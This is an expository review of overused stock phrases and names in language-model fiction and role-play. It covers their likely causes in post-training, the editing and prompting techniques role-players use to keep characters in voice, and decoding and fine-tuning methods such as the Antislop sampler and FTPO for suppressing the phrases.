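| Elara | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| stammered | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
| said voice devoid | 693 |
| felt profound sense | 550 |

Models' overuse of the character name Elara has become a research subject of its own, as in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026). Paech and colleagues found that some models use a less conspicuous pattern, the construction "It's not X, it's Y," at 6.3 times the human rate.

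The name Elara isn't necessarily thousands of times as annoying. To see why, using invented numbers, suppose a model writes 2,000 stories of 1,000 words each, or 2 million words in total, and the human collection has 100 million words.

| Invented item | Model's uses | Per million words | Human uses | Per million words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare name | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
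| A rare adverb | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 500 |
| A common phrase | 1,200 | 600 | 10,000 | 100 | 6 |

The adverb's ratio is 5 / 0.01 = 500, and the common phrase's is 600 / 100 = 6. Someone whose role-play runs to 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, has a roughly even chance of meeting the adverb once. They meet the common phrase about 60 times, where a human author would have used it ten times. The common phrase drives them to start a list, even though its ratio is much smaller.

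Rare words get huge ratios because the denominator is close to zero, and that also makes the ratios fragile. If one more human author had used the adverb, its ratio would drop from 500 to 250 without any change in the model. If no human had used it, the ratio would have no value at all. (The settings that Paech and colleagues published treat phrases missing from the human collection as a separate group.)

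Both effects appear in real data. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that models produced "one of the most" 2,787 times in a large collection, compared with 870 times in the human one. If the collections are about the same size, the models used the phrase only 3.2 times as often, but that amounts to nearly 2,000 extra uses. By contrast, *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) notes that its measure of overuse picks out words that are rare or missing in the human text, such as "revitalize".

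The results also depend on the human text used for comparison. For phrases, Paech and colleagues used Reddit fiction and old books from Project Gutenberg, which are a reasonable match for stories. For single words, they used wordfreq, a database of word frequencies in general English. "Stammered" is far more common in novels than in news reports, so part of its 2,043 comes from the difference between fiction and general English. The phrase ratios are therefore better evidence than the single-word ratios.

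The prompts also affect word counts. Paech and colleagues listed the 120 most over-represented words for each of 67 models. "Flickered" appeared on 98.5% of the lists, "muttered" on 82.1%, "containment" on 77.6% and "addendum" on 74.6%. The last two are common in a popular kind of internet horror story written as laboratory reports. Some of the prompts probably asked for such a story, which would explain why the models used those words so often.

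The counts largely support the role-players' complaints. Of the 20 three-word phrases most commonly overused across the 67 models, 11 have a clear counterpart in Sukino's list, including "voice barely whisper", "casting long shadows" and "could shake feeling". The two sources may not be fully independent, since ban lists and research code circulate among the same hobbyists. Raw counts, as well as ratios, show the overuse. Mistral Small 3.1 used "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts, an average of more than once per story.

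None of the 20 shared phrases or 20 shared words is an assistant phrase. The design almost guaranteed this, because the models were writing stories, not playing a character while a user questioned them. In the published settings, Gemma is told that it is an uncensored writer, and a filter keeps refusals out of the training data that the pipeline produces. So the ratios confirm that stock prose is real and measurable, but neither they nor the lists show how often assistant-voice leakage happens.

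### Does post-training cause it?

Base models learned the phrases on these lists, such as voices dropping to a whisper, from romances and fan fiction written by people. A model that simply reproduced its sources would use each phrase about as often as they do. Models use them more often than that, and researchers mostly suspect post-training is the cause.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) takes the closest look at individual words, in medical writing. Juzek and Ward gave the base and instruct versions of a small Llama model the first halves of 9,853 research abstracts from 2020 and asked each version to continue them. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the instruct model 51.4 times. For "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. Of the 814 words that the instruct model used significantly more than the base model, it also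 used 813 significantly more than the people who wrote the abstracts.

"Theanine", the name of a compound found in tea, is an example of the rare-word problem. Its rate rose from 0.6 to 10.7 per million, but the base model had used it only once or twice in all. Nobody trained Llama to favor the word, and Juzek and Ward concede that some of the words are noise of this sort.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether the people who choose between replies during post-training could be the cause. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire such raters in poorer countries, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length on the same subject. One abstract in each pair had more of the suspect words, and participants preferred it in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that passed quality checks.

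This preference is slight, only just above chance. Juzek and Ward argue that training repeats the comparison so many times that a slight preference can become a strong habit. The mechanism is plausible, and it matches what Meta's researchers found with emoji in their character models. But the experiment tested "nuanced" in medical abstracts, not role-play phrases such as whitening knuckles.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) examined a broader property of stories, how surprising their words are. It used two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The first stage after the base model is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. A later stage trains on preferred and rejected answers. Each copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and a base model from the other family then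 measured how surprising each word was.

Post-training made the stories more predictable. When scored by an outside model, OLMo-2's trained stories were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising than its base stories, and Zephyr's were about 24% to 25% less surprising. Nearly all of that drop came at the first stage, from imitating examples, and the preference stage added nothing further. When the family's own trained model did the scoring, the stories kept getting less surprising at the preference stage. The examples seem to teach a general chatbot style, and the preferences then seem to strengthen a style specific to the model family, though this interpretation rests on two small models.

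Predictability is also an imperfect measure of cliché. A base model's story may be hard to predict because it is original or because it drifts off topic halfway through. Coherent stories are easier to predict, so some of the drop in unpredictability is probably an improvement.

*Generative AI mode collapse* describes a loss of diversity or creativity after post-training. This general finding has a good deal of support, but the size of the loss varies. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models along three training routes. Two of the routes used the same sequence of methods on different data and ended with different amounts of diversity, so the choice of training examples also affects how much is lost.

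Post-training can even remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes in ten essays from Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used 0.49 per thousand words and the instruct model used none, while an OpenAI model used 14.03. The Llama comparison is weak evidence because the base model used only four dashes in 8,186 words. The gap between the Llama instruct model and the OpenAI model is much harder to attribute to chance.

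*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) tested models on a task similar to following a character card. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the experiment gave models 500 words of human text and told them to write the next 500 in the same style, tone and diction. Instruct models used present participles ("leaning on his agility") at two to five times the human rate, and up to twice as many nouns made from verbs and adjectives, such as "destruction" and "consumption". The Llama base models stayed closer to the human rates.

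The study concludes that instruction training gives models a dense, noun-heavy style and limits their ability to mimic others. Sir Hugh, for example, would say "a consideration of the dangers of the crossing" where he ought to say "we'll drown". No list of banned phrases would catch this style, and it persists even when the model is given a sample of another. That persistence makes it closer to a register leak than stock phrases about shivers are, however often they appear.

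### Favourite words by family

The most overused words differ a good deal between models. In slides on the same line of research, Reinhart (2025) lists "camaraderie" (162 times the human rate) and "tapestry" (155 times) as the top two for GPT-4o, and "unease" (63 times) and "palpable" (47 times) for Llama 3. If stock prose came from the assistant persona itself, one would expect it to be much the same in every model, since the big companies' assistants are all courteous, careful and keen to help.

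*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) avoids the trouble with rare words by using a simpler measure, the share of a model's poems that contain a given word at least once. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, but the use of other words varied by model. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, depending on model size, while no other model used it in more than 2%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems.

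Paech and colleagues likewise found that models from one family overuse similar words and that families differ. Overuse of "plea" is hard to explain as a trait of a helpful assistant. It more likely comes from a quirk in Google's training data or in what its raters or reward models scored highly.

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* suggests that models may share words because companies trained them on overlapping examples, or because one model learned from another's output. If so, a single model's tics could spread through the industry. Alternatively, the models may all have been trained on the same fan fiction. Overlap between finished models is consistent with either explanation.

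### What a base-model comparison would add

Most of these counts compare a finished chat model with human writing, which shows that a phrase is overused but not when the overuse began. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on "not X but Y", suggests two sources: the advertising copy and motivational posts in the original training text, and the later preference training. It notes that its measurements can't distinguish between them without a comparison of base and trained models.

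A useful experiment would give the same story openings to a base model and to the copy saved after each later training stage, then count the role-players' phrases in the output. The sampling settings would have to be identical, because cutting off unlikely words makes any model's writing more conventional. If the base model already used these phrases far more than human authors do, the cause would lie in the pretraining text or in how the model learned from it. A jump after supervised fine-tuning would point to the training examples, and a jump after preference training would point to the raters. Counting "however, it's important" in the same stories would show whether the assistant's phrases appear at the same stage as the clichés.

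The base model would need to be old or have well-documented training data. Recent collections of web text include a lot of chatbot writing, so a new base model may have learned "barely above a whisper" from other chatbots before any post-training.

The experiment would also need a lot of text. Nik Khah and Bahreini already have stories from every stage of two model families, but each copy wrote only about 200 stories of at most 220 tokens, or at most about 33,000 words in total. A phrase that occurs 100 times per million words would appear about three times in a sample that size, too few to distinguish a doubling in its frequency from chance.

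## Prompting and editing to keep a character in voice

A ban list can't catch a lecture or an offer of help that the model words differently each time, so role-players also edit the model's context. They rewrite the character card, add reminders and delete bad replies. Since the model stays the same and only its context changes, each workaround is an informal experiment on the model's tendency to slip into the assistant voice. Guide writers say which methods work, but nobody has logged how often they do.

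### The work-assistant theory

Much of the advice rests on Sukino's two-part theory. The first part is that companies build language models as work assistants, which shouldn't make things up, so they treat what role-players call creativity as hallucination and train the models to avoid it. On this account, nobody trains the model to stay in character, challenge the user or push a story forward, so a user who only reacts to the last message gets a generic reply.

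Sukino holds that the beginning and end of the context influence the next reply most, and that the chat history is "like a bible" for the model. If so, a few replies in the character's voice should do more to override the model's default voice than an instruction to stay in character.

Sukino's own example counts against a strong version of the first part. In a session with Mistral Small Instruct 2501, which had no further training for role-play, the model filled a room with books and later had the character, Lucille, look for something under a pile of them. A model trained to avoid invention at all costs would not do that. Sukino picked the session to make a point, so it can't show how often such a model plays well, but assistant training had clearly not removed the ability. Sukino also gives a simpler explanation for passive characters: a short message from the user leaves the model little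 to build on. A base model would have the same problem.

### Writing the card in the character's voice

When a character seems flat, Sukino suggests rewriting the description in the first person, as an introduction in the character's own slang. For Sir Hugh, "a brave but cautious knight who dislikes rivers" might become "I have lost two horses and a cousin to rivers, and I miss the horses." Word choice matters too. Sukino's pompous Reginald, for example, "contemplates" rather than "thinks."

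kingbri, in *MinimALIstic (Ali:Chat Lite)*, goes further and writes part of the card as an interview. The character, a physics student called Manami, answers prompts such as "Personality?" in speech and gestures. She says that she is pretty smart, then puts her head in her hands at the thought of her course. With her other traits in a compact list, her card shrank from about 1,300 tokens to 599. The interview goes in the description field, so it stays in the context for good, whereas ordinary example messages drop out.

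If the same model sounds like a knight with one description and a help desk with another, the assistant voice was filling a gap in the card, and a few hundred words were enough to replace it. But people who rewrite a card usually add facts too, such as the horses and the cousin, and kingbri's format also keeps the samples in the context longer. A fair test of the wording would put the same facts in both versions and start a new chat for each.

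A first-person card can confuse a model that should narrate in the third person, so Sukino offers a second version of one card that changes "I am" to "Maria is" and keeps the slang. If both versions work, the benefit probably comes from the character's diction rather than the grammatical person.

### The first message and the examples

According to Sillycard's *Silly Tavern character card fields (3/5)*, the card specification requires the character to speak first, using the opening message on the card. The context therefore contains a message in the character's voice before the user types anything. The card's creator wrote this message, but the model continues from it as it would from a message of its own. SillyTavern recommends a long opening message because a short one makes short replies more likely later.

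Sukino gives an example of how much the opening message can affect the format of a role-play. An opening that narrates Anna sitting down, opening Discord and messaging "hey, are u on?" produces a story that begins with texting. An opening that consists only of "hey, are u on?" produces a simulated text chat, despite an assistant's usual habit of writing at length. But format is easier to copy than voice, and Anna could keep her messages to five words and still sound like an assistant by offering help.

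Example messages give the model more samples of the character's voice. SillyTavern can keep them in the context permanently, which lets a user test why a long-running character has lost his voice. If Sir Hugh stays in character with his examples pinned, the problem was that they had been dropping out of the context. If he still starts to sound like an adviser, something else is the cause.

### Reminders near the end of the context

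A user can also repeat an instruction close to the point where the model starts writing. SillyTavern's *Author's Note* describes text that the software inserts at a chosen depth in the chat and at a chosen interval. The closer the text is to the bottom, the more it affects the next reply. Post-history instructions come after the whole chat, and SillyTavern's developers write that models usually prioritize them over the main prompt. Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1* (2025) explains that the second version of the card format lets a character's creator supply these instructions. MegaNova's *How to Use Post-History Instructions to Prevent Character Drift* also says that later text has more influence, although MegaNova is promoting a character editor with a field for them.

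When a reminder works, it shows that the card had lost influence, but not what had replaced it. Distance alone could weaken a description, whatever the model's default persona. The interval setting allows a better test. Suppose the software inserts "Sir Hugh is blunt and answers in one breath" at every fourth message. If he is blunt in that reply and helpful in the next three, the pull returns as soon as the reminder goes. If he stays blunt in between, his own recent replies are carrying the voice. (Researchers have tried restoring a persona prompt in a controlled experiment as well.)

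Changing the main prompt in the middle of a chat has less effect. According to SillyTavern, the model treats the existing messages as if they had followed the new prompt. If a user adds "speak like a medieval knight" to the main prompt after 40 messages of polite advice, the model treats that advice as examples of how a medieval knight speaks.

Sphiratrioth, who makes ready-made settings for other users, similarly warns in *Silly Tavern Presets* that new settings often fail in an old chat, where the replies keep their previous length and grammatical person. Sphiratrioth recommends starting a new chat, but adds that reloading SillyTavern also works. Reloading doesn't alter the chat history, so at least some of these failures look like software faults rather than the model imitating its earlier replies.

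The instructions can also cause the problem. NG, in *Silly Tavern*, blames overly aggressive prompts for much of the trouble with character cards, and suggests blanking the main prompt and the post-history instructions to compare the results. If Sir Hugh improves without them, the user's rules were making him stilted. SillyTavern's developers advise telling the model what to do rather than what not to do, because it follows such instructions more easily. This also applies to instructions to avoid listed phrases.

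### Removing a leaked reply

According to SillyTavern's *Chatting*, users can edit a bad reply, delete it, generate a different one (a "swipe") or exclude it from what the model receives. Sukino and SillyTavern's developers urge users to act before writing another message. Sukino particularly warns against arguing with the model, because this in effect asks for more of the same.

The ford example shows why. The context contains Sir Hugh's character card, his good first answer about drowning in mail, and his second answer, where the assistant's voice leaked in with several factors to consider. The traveller next wants to ask whose banner is flying on the far bank. Before asking, the traveller can do one of three things about the leak.

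The traveller might ignore the leaked answer and ask about the banner, or might complain, "You're a knight. Stop talking like an assistant and giving me options." The model would probably reply to the complaint, "Of course! I apologise for the confusion, and I'll speak as Sir Hugh from now on." The user could instead replace the leaked answer with "I have told you. Drowned men get no straw," and then ask about the banner.

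| What the traveller does | Earlier replies the model can imitate | Most recent reply |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the leak in | One from a knight, one from an adviser | A list of considerations |
| Argues with it | One from a knight, two from an assistant | An apology and a promise |
| Edits it out | Two from a knight | A grim remark about straw |

Arguing with the chatbot produces the worst context of the three, because the user's complaint turns the scene into a conversation between a customer and a service, and the chatbot's promise to speak as Sir Hugh is itself in the assistant voice.

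One problem for the theory is that if a post-history instruction works, a complaint should too, since both are recent text in almost the same place. Perhaps a complaint does work for a reply or two, because instruct models are good at following their latest instructions. But each new message leaves the complaint further from the end of the context, while the software puts a post-history instruction back at the end each time. The complaint also draws an apology, which stays in the chat. A user could separate these effects from the effect of the wording by putting the same angry sentence in the post-history instructions. If it works there, the apology and the growing distance caused the earlier failure. If it still fails, the wording is at fault.

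Swiping is the cleanest experiment because the model receives the same context each time. If Sir Hugh leaks once and the next four swipes are in voice, the leak was due to chance. If 20 swipes in a row offer to compare the options, the assistant voice is by far the most likely continuation of that context. SillyTavern's developers recommend changing the prompt before regenerating, which may get a good reply sooner but makes it impossible to tell whether the new prompt or chance fixed the problem.

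With programs such as KoboldCPP, SillyTavern can show the alternatives to each word of the latest reply and how probable each one was. If the reply began with "There", as in "There are several factors", the user can see whether "In" or "Nay" was nearly as probable. For stubborn swipes, Sukino suggests a setting called Exclude Top Choices, which sometimes stops the model from using its most probable words. If that brings the knight back, his words were already among the likely options but were less probable than the assistant's. Sukino advises switching the setting off afterwards because it makes the model worse at following the card.

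### Continuing from a half-written line

Sukino's next method is to delete the bad part of a reply, type the start of a better sentence and press "Continue". The traveller's player might write, "By God's teeth, if you ask me once more about that river," and the model would continue the sentence as if it had generated the opening itself.

The first words of a reply shape the rest. A list is almost unavoidable after "There are several factors to consider", whereas few help-desk answers begin with an oath. If a player writes the knight's opening words and the model continues in character, this suggests that the assistant voice enters at the start of a reply and has less influence once a sentence has begun in another style. However, the player has supplied some of the knight's voice, so the test is how long it lasts after the player's words end. If a reply begins with an oath but ends by asking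 whether the traveller would like to hear some alternatives, the assistant voice has returned within a paragraph.

A failure to stay in voice is harder to interpret on services that accept only a list of messages. On these services, SillyTavern normally handles "Continue" by adding an instruction to carry on, and its documentation warns that the new text may not follow smoothly from the old. The model might answer the instruction instead of finishing the sentence, and the format would then be partly responsible for any sudden change of voice where the new text begins.

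### Starting afresh from a summary

Sukino considers a chat beyond saving if months of messages are already full of clichés and out-of-character replies. In that case, Sukino advises summarising the plot and starting a new chat, or hiding the old messages from the model. SillyTavern has an extension that writes summaries automatically.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models write replies in real chatbot conversations, including some about creative writing, with different amounts of the history. When the researchers cut each earlier reply to a one-sentence summary, the new replies were often as good as with the full history, and sometimes better. They were also about 25% shorter, because models with the full history tended to repeat old answers. The researchers describe errors and stylistic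 quirks spreading from one reply to the next, which they call context pollution.

In that study, another language model, GPT-5, rated whether a reply answered the user well and kept to the topic, but it didn't rate voice. A summary preserves plot much better than voice. For example, Sir Hugh's line about reaching the bottom by vespers would become "Sir Hugh advised against crossing." Summarizing removes good samples of a character's voice along with the bad, so the new chat depends heavily on the card, the opening message and any old replies the user copies over. If the model writes the summary, it may also use the detached tone that Sukino blames for flat characters.

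### Studies of models imitating themselves

The second part of Sukino's theory has good support from work on ordinary tasks. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that models taking a series of actions in an environment copied their own earlier responses as if these were examples to follow. In identical situations, a longer context made the copying stronger. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate how closely a model's final answer resembled its previous one. The ratings had the same distribution whether the preceding conversation was of high or low quality, which fits Sukino's claim that models copy good messages just as they copy bad ones.

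*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested the closest situation to a user leaving a leaked reply in the chat. It inserted errors into a model's earlier answers and measured the model's accuracy at the hundredth turn. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when the model reasons at length before it answers. If the same is true of voice, a reasoning model should be less likely to follow one leaked reply with another. Sukino does find that reasoning models keep to a character's definition better, though their writing can be drier.

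*Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on spatial reasoning problems with and without two wrong answers earlier in the chat. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between the two was 0.13, indistinguishable from zero in that sample, so its success on a problem in a clean chat barely predicted its success after the errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.52. A character who passes a short test may therefore still be easy to push out of voice, more so on some models than on others.

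The nearest thing to a controlled test of editing comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, such as a maths problem or a piece of code, and replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

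A shorter context can't explain that gain. In a smaller set of conversations, the gain was 0.069 with a single "Acknowledged" and 0.068 when Li and colleagues repeated the word to match the length of the original reply.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the outcome, but for 57.6% of the replies, replacement made no difference. The first figure somewhat overstates the benefit of editing, because they tried about six replacements per conversation and counted any success, and some conversations chosen for their bad results would probably have improved after any small change. Even so, a few replies seem to cause most of the harm, which favours Sukino's habit of fixing a bad reply immediately over purging the whole history.

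These experiments measured whether answers were correct. A knight's manner of speaking may behave differently, and could well be easier to restore. Replacing a reply with "Acknowledged" only removes a bad example, while a role-player who edits a leak also supplies a good one.

### A weak pull that feeds on itself, or a persistent one

Two quite different models could produce the same bad chat. Let *a* be the chance that a reply leaks when the previous reply was in voice, and *b* the chance that it leaks when the previous reply also leaked. If the user never edits anything, the long-run share of leaked replies, *s*, satisfies

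s = a(1 − s) + bs, so s = a / (1 + a − b)

Here are two models with invented numbers:

| | a | b | Leaked replies per 100 with no editing | Leaked replies per 100 if the user fixes each one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pull that feeds on itself | 5% | 90% | 33 | 5 |
| Persistent pull | 30% | 35% | 32 | 30 |

If a user leaves every leak in the chat, about a third of the replies leak with either model, so the user can't tell the two apart. If the user corrects each leak, every reply follows one in voice, so only *a* matters, and the user makes five corrections per 100 replies with one model and 30 with the other. Real replies depend on more than the previous one, but the same reasoning applies. If a few edited lines restore the voice for a long stretch, the pull toward the assistant voice is weak at each turn and grows as the model imitates earlier leaks, but if the user has to keep correcting,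 the pull is persistent.

Sukino's account seems closer to the first model. Sukino writes that users will always have to "babysit" the AI to some extent, but that those who catch problems early will "barely need to edit anything at all". That suggests *a* is low but above zero. But this is one person's impression, and it covers every kind of unwanted text, including clichés and replies in which the model takes over the user's character. Experienced users also write fuller messages, which helps the character whether or not they edit. And the people who write guides are the ones who stuck with the hobby; someone who had to fix every third reply may have changed models or given up.

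Both numbers would be easy to measure. A user could take one scene in which Sir Hugh has been in voice throughout, swipe 50 times and count the leaks, then add a leaked reply to the end of the scene and repeat the count. With the invented figures, the clean scene would give two or three leaks on the first model and about 15 on the second, a difference too large to be chance. Someone would have to repeat the test with other scenes and characters, because a request for advice is more likely to bring out the assistant voice than a sword fight is.

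Even a high value of *b* would be weak evidence about the assistant persona in particular, since models copy whatever they have just written. If Sir Hugh swears by God's teeth twice, he will probably do so a third time. A user could better test for a pull towards the assistant by putting one help-desk answer into a chat with a knight and one knightly answer into an ordinary assistant chat, then comparing how long each voice lasts. If both fade after a reply or two, imitation is enough to explain them. If only the help-desk voice persists, that would be evidence of the pull.

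## Telling, blocking and training models out of stock phrases

Editing a bad reply fixes one chat, but the same clichés turn up in the next. A user who wants to stop a phrase from recurring can tell the model not to use it, ban the tokens that make it up, ban the whole string, or train the model further. Anyone can write an instruction, and many online services accept token bans. String bans require software such as KoboldCPP, and training requires the model's weights.

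### Telling the model not to

Sukino calls prompting against clichés unreliable and warns that forbidding a word still puts it in the context. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested this kind of instruction on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each of 2,500 prompts had one obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana measured how likely the model was to give that answer, then added an instruction not to use the word and sampled 16 answers per prompt.

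The model used the word anyway in 5% of the answers when the word had started with a probability under 20%, and in 44% when it had started at 80% or more. So the instruction made the most likely words less common but didn't reliably prevent them.

On average, the instruction had almost no effect on the probability of the unlikely words. It lowered the word's probability by 0.02 in the 942 low-probability prompts where the model obeyed, and raised it by 0.41 in the 62 where the model disobeyed.

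People often say such failures happen because naming a word makes the model more likely to use it. Rana found some support for this, since the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and only 13% of successes. But in the other failures, the instruction either lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it.

A stock phrase covers both ends of Rana's scale. Before the phrase starts, "barely above a whisper" is one of many ways to continue. After "her voice barely above a", the word "whisper" is almost certain, and an instruction against it has to overcome that high probability. The instruction would therefore need to work before the phrase starts, where Rana's had no average effect. This extrapolates from one model's one-word answers, and the results may well differ for a scene in a story.

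In role-play, thousands of words may also separate the instruction from the reply. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models, putting up to 1,024 tokens of other text between "do not mention X" and the point where they measured the probability of X. They report that X became more likely in most of the models, with the largest increase when the text in between was on the same topic. A role-play chat consists almost entirely of such text, so a rule at the top of the prompt ought to work badly there.

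This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The main measure compares the word's probability with its probability after the longest filler, when the instruction is furthest away. Some of the rebound may therefore occur only because the word had appeared recently. Several of the nine models, such as GPT-2 Small, were never trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, which was, showed almost no rebound.

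### Twenty models and their favourite names

The largest test on fiction is *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. Between May and July 2026, it had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, most of which had to incorporate five pictograms in a set order. It compared eight strategies, including no instruction, a general instruction to avoid clichéd names, and a list of the model's own 20 most frequent names with an instruction not to use them. For each strategy, it calculated the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name.

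With no instruction, the chance averaged 7.3%. The general instruction raised it in 13 of the 20 models and by 1.1 percentage points on average, though a rise that small could be random variation. The explicit list cut it by 5.1 points.

Rana recommends not naming the forbidden word, for example by writing "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris". With character names, naming the forbidden ones worked better. Perhaps a general instruction fails because the model has to identify which names are clichés, and a model that keeps choosing Elara may not classify that name as one.

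The researchers also counted the first four words of sentences. "In the heart of" was the most common way to open an English story, and 13 of the 20 models used it. They report that telling models to avoid clichés either barely changed how often such openers appeared or made them more common. In the most striking case, an anti-cliché prompt raised one opener's share from 32.5% to 53.8%.

That case deserves less weight than the size of the increase suggests. The researchers don't say which model or language it came from. The percentages match 26 and 43 stories out of 80, and each model wrote about 80 English stories under each strategy. With 20 models and four languages to choose from, one increase of 17 stories could easily be chance. The researchers also describe this prompt as an instruction to avoid clichéd names, so it may not have mentioned openings. The evidence suggests that a general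 instruction about clichés doesn't fix openers, but not that it usually makes them much worse.

### Banning single tokens

A token ban stops the model from ever generating a particular token, which can be a word or a piece of a word. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model might split into "cat" and "atonic". The ban acts on the first token, so blocking "catatonic" also blocks "cat" and every other word that starts with that token, which might include "catapult".

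Token bans work worse for phrases, because phrases tend to start with common words. The first token of "as an ai" is "as", so banning it would also block "as stubborn as a mule". Sukino warns that pasting the ban list into software that can only ban tokens "will break the model".

Paech and colleagues measured how much token bans damage the writing of Gemma 3 12B. The model wrote 1,000 stories under each condition, and GPT-5 scored the writing out of 100. The untreated model scored 67.8. With token bans for 8,000 patterns, it scored 28, and the stories were repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The researchers consider token bans unusable at 2,000 patterns.

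### Banning whole strings with the Antislop Sampler

A string ban removes a phrase after the model has generated all of it. KoboldCpp added the feature in version 1.76, the "shivers down your spine edition". The program displays text with a slight delay to allow time for removing a phrase. That version allowed 48 banned phrases. Sukino's list has 364 entries, so the limit has presumably risen since.

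Paech and colleagues' version, the Antislop Sampler, has adjustable strength. Suppose the user has banned "barely above a whisper" and the model is using the phrase to describe the voice of Sir Hugh's squire.

1. **Detect.** The sampler checks the text against the ban list after every token. It lets "barely above a" pass, because the next word could be "murmur". When "whisper" arrives, the phrase is complete and the sampler acts.
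2. **Go back.** It returns to the first token of the phrase, "barely", and discards everything from there.
3. **Lower the probability.** It reduces the probability of that token according to the formula p_new = p_old · 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (practically absolute).
4. **Resample.** It drops any word whose probability is too far below that of the best candidate, then draws again from those left.

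With a strength of 0.2, the multiplier is 10^(−2), or 0.01. The table uses invented probabilities for the word after "his voice" and drops any candidate whose probability is less than a tenth of the highest.

| Next word | Original probability | After the ban | Chance in the new draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| barely | 0.60 | 0.006 | dropped |
| low | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
| rough | 0.12 | 0.12 | 30% |
| like | 0.08 | 0.08 | 20% |

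After the ban, the best candidate is "low" at 0.20, so the cut-off is 0.02, and "barely" drops out because it is below that. The other three keep their proportions, and the squire has an even chance of speaking in a low voice. But "voice low" is also a cliché, and it is on TheDrummer's list.

A weak ban can also fail to block a word. In Paech and colleagues' example, a user bans "tapestry" at the same strength, then asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. "Tapestry" starts with a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. The ban lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely and misses the cut-off. The sampler therefore writes "Tapestry" and ignores that occurrence from then on to avoid getting stuck in a loop.

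At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the banned phrases from ordinary stories and still allowed them when a prompt required them. That would suit a role-player who wants to stop a knight from saying "as an AI" but may later want a robot character to say it.

On Gemma 3 12B, the sampler suppressed every banned pattern with no loss of writing quality, even with 8,000 patterns. It can also search for patterns whose wording varies. In a test on another small model, it eliminated "It's not X, it's Y".

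Blocking phrases slows the system down. It produced 69% less text per second with 1,000 banned patterns and 96% less with 8,000. A reply that used to take ten seconds would take about 32 seconds with the shorter list and more than four minutes with the longer one. Paech and colleagues describe the measured slowdowns as worst cases, and part of the delay comes from an implementation that generates text in chunks before checking it. A list of a few hundred phrases should cause less delay.

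### Training the phrases out

Training avoids the delay by changing the model itself. Paech and colleagues' method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), uses training examples from the sampler. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the token it rejected and the ones it could have written instead. In one example, the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is "Elara", and the acceptable ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

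The training adjusts the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. For each acceptable token c and the rejected token r, it looks at the gap between their scores:

Δ = y[c] − y[r]

Training increases an acceptable token's lead over the overused one, Δ, towards a margin m, and pushes less hard as the lead approaches m. The weight on each acceptable token is (m − Δ)/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1. With the default margin of 2, "Freya" gets full weight if it trails "Elara" by 1 and half weight if it leads by 1. Once it leads by 2, the weight is zero and training stops increasing the lead.

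Two penalties keep the rest of the model in place:

L = L_pref + λ_target · L_target + λ_nontarget · L_nontarget

L_pref is the push just described. L_target penalizes large changes to the scores of the rejected and acceptable tokens, but not small ones. L_nontarget penalizes any change to the score of any other token. In one run on Gemma, the rejected tokens' scores fell by an average of 3.93, the acceptable tokens' scores rose by 1.23, and the others moved by 0.26. Together, the first two changes shift the gap by 5.16, enough to cut the odds of "Elara" against "Freya" by a factor of about 170.

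When Paech and colleagues effectively switched off the stopping rule, the model began repeating single words and its writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6.

They compared FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard way of training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Their DPO runs used the same examples, but with one acceptable token for each rejected one, and DPO has no point at which it stops widening the gap. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B, whose untreated score was 67.8:

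| Banned patterns | FTPO: suppressed | FTPO: writing quality | DPO: suppressed | DPO: writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 82% | 63.0 |
| 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 81% | 58.2 |
| 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 81% | 54.6 |
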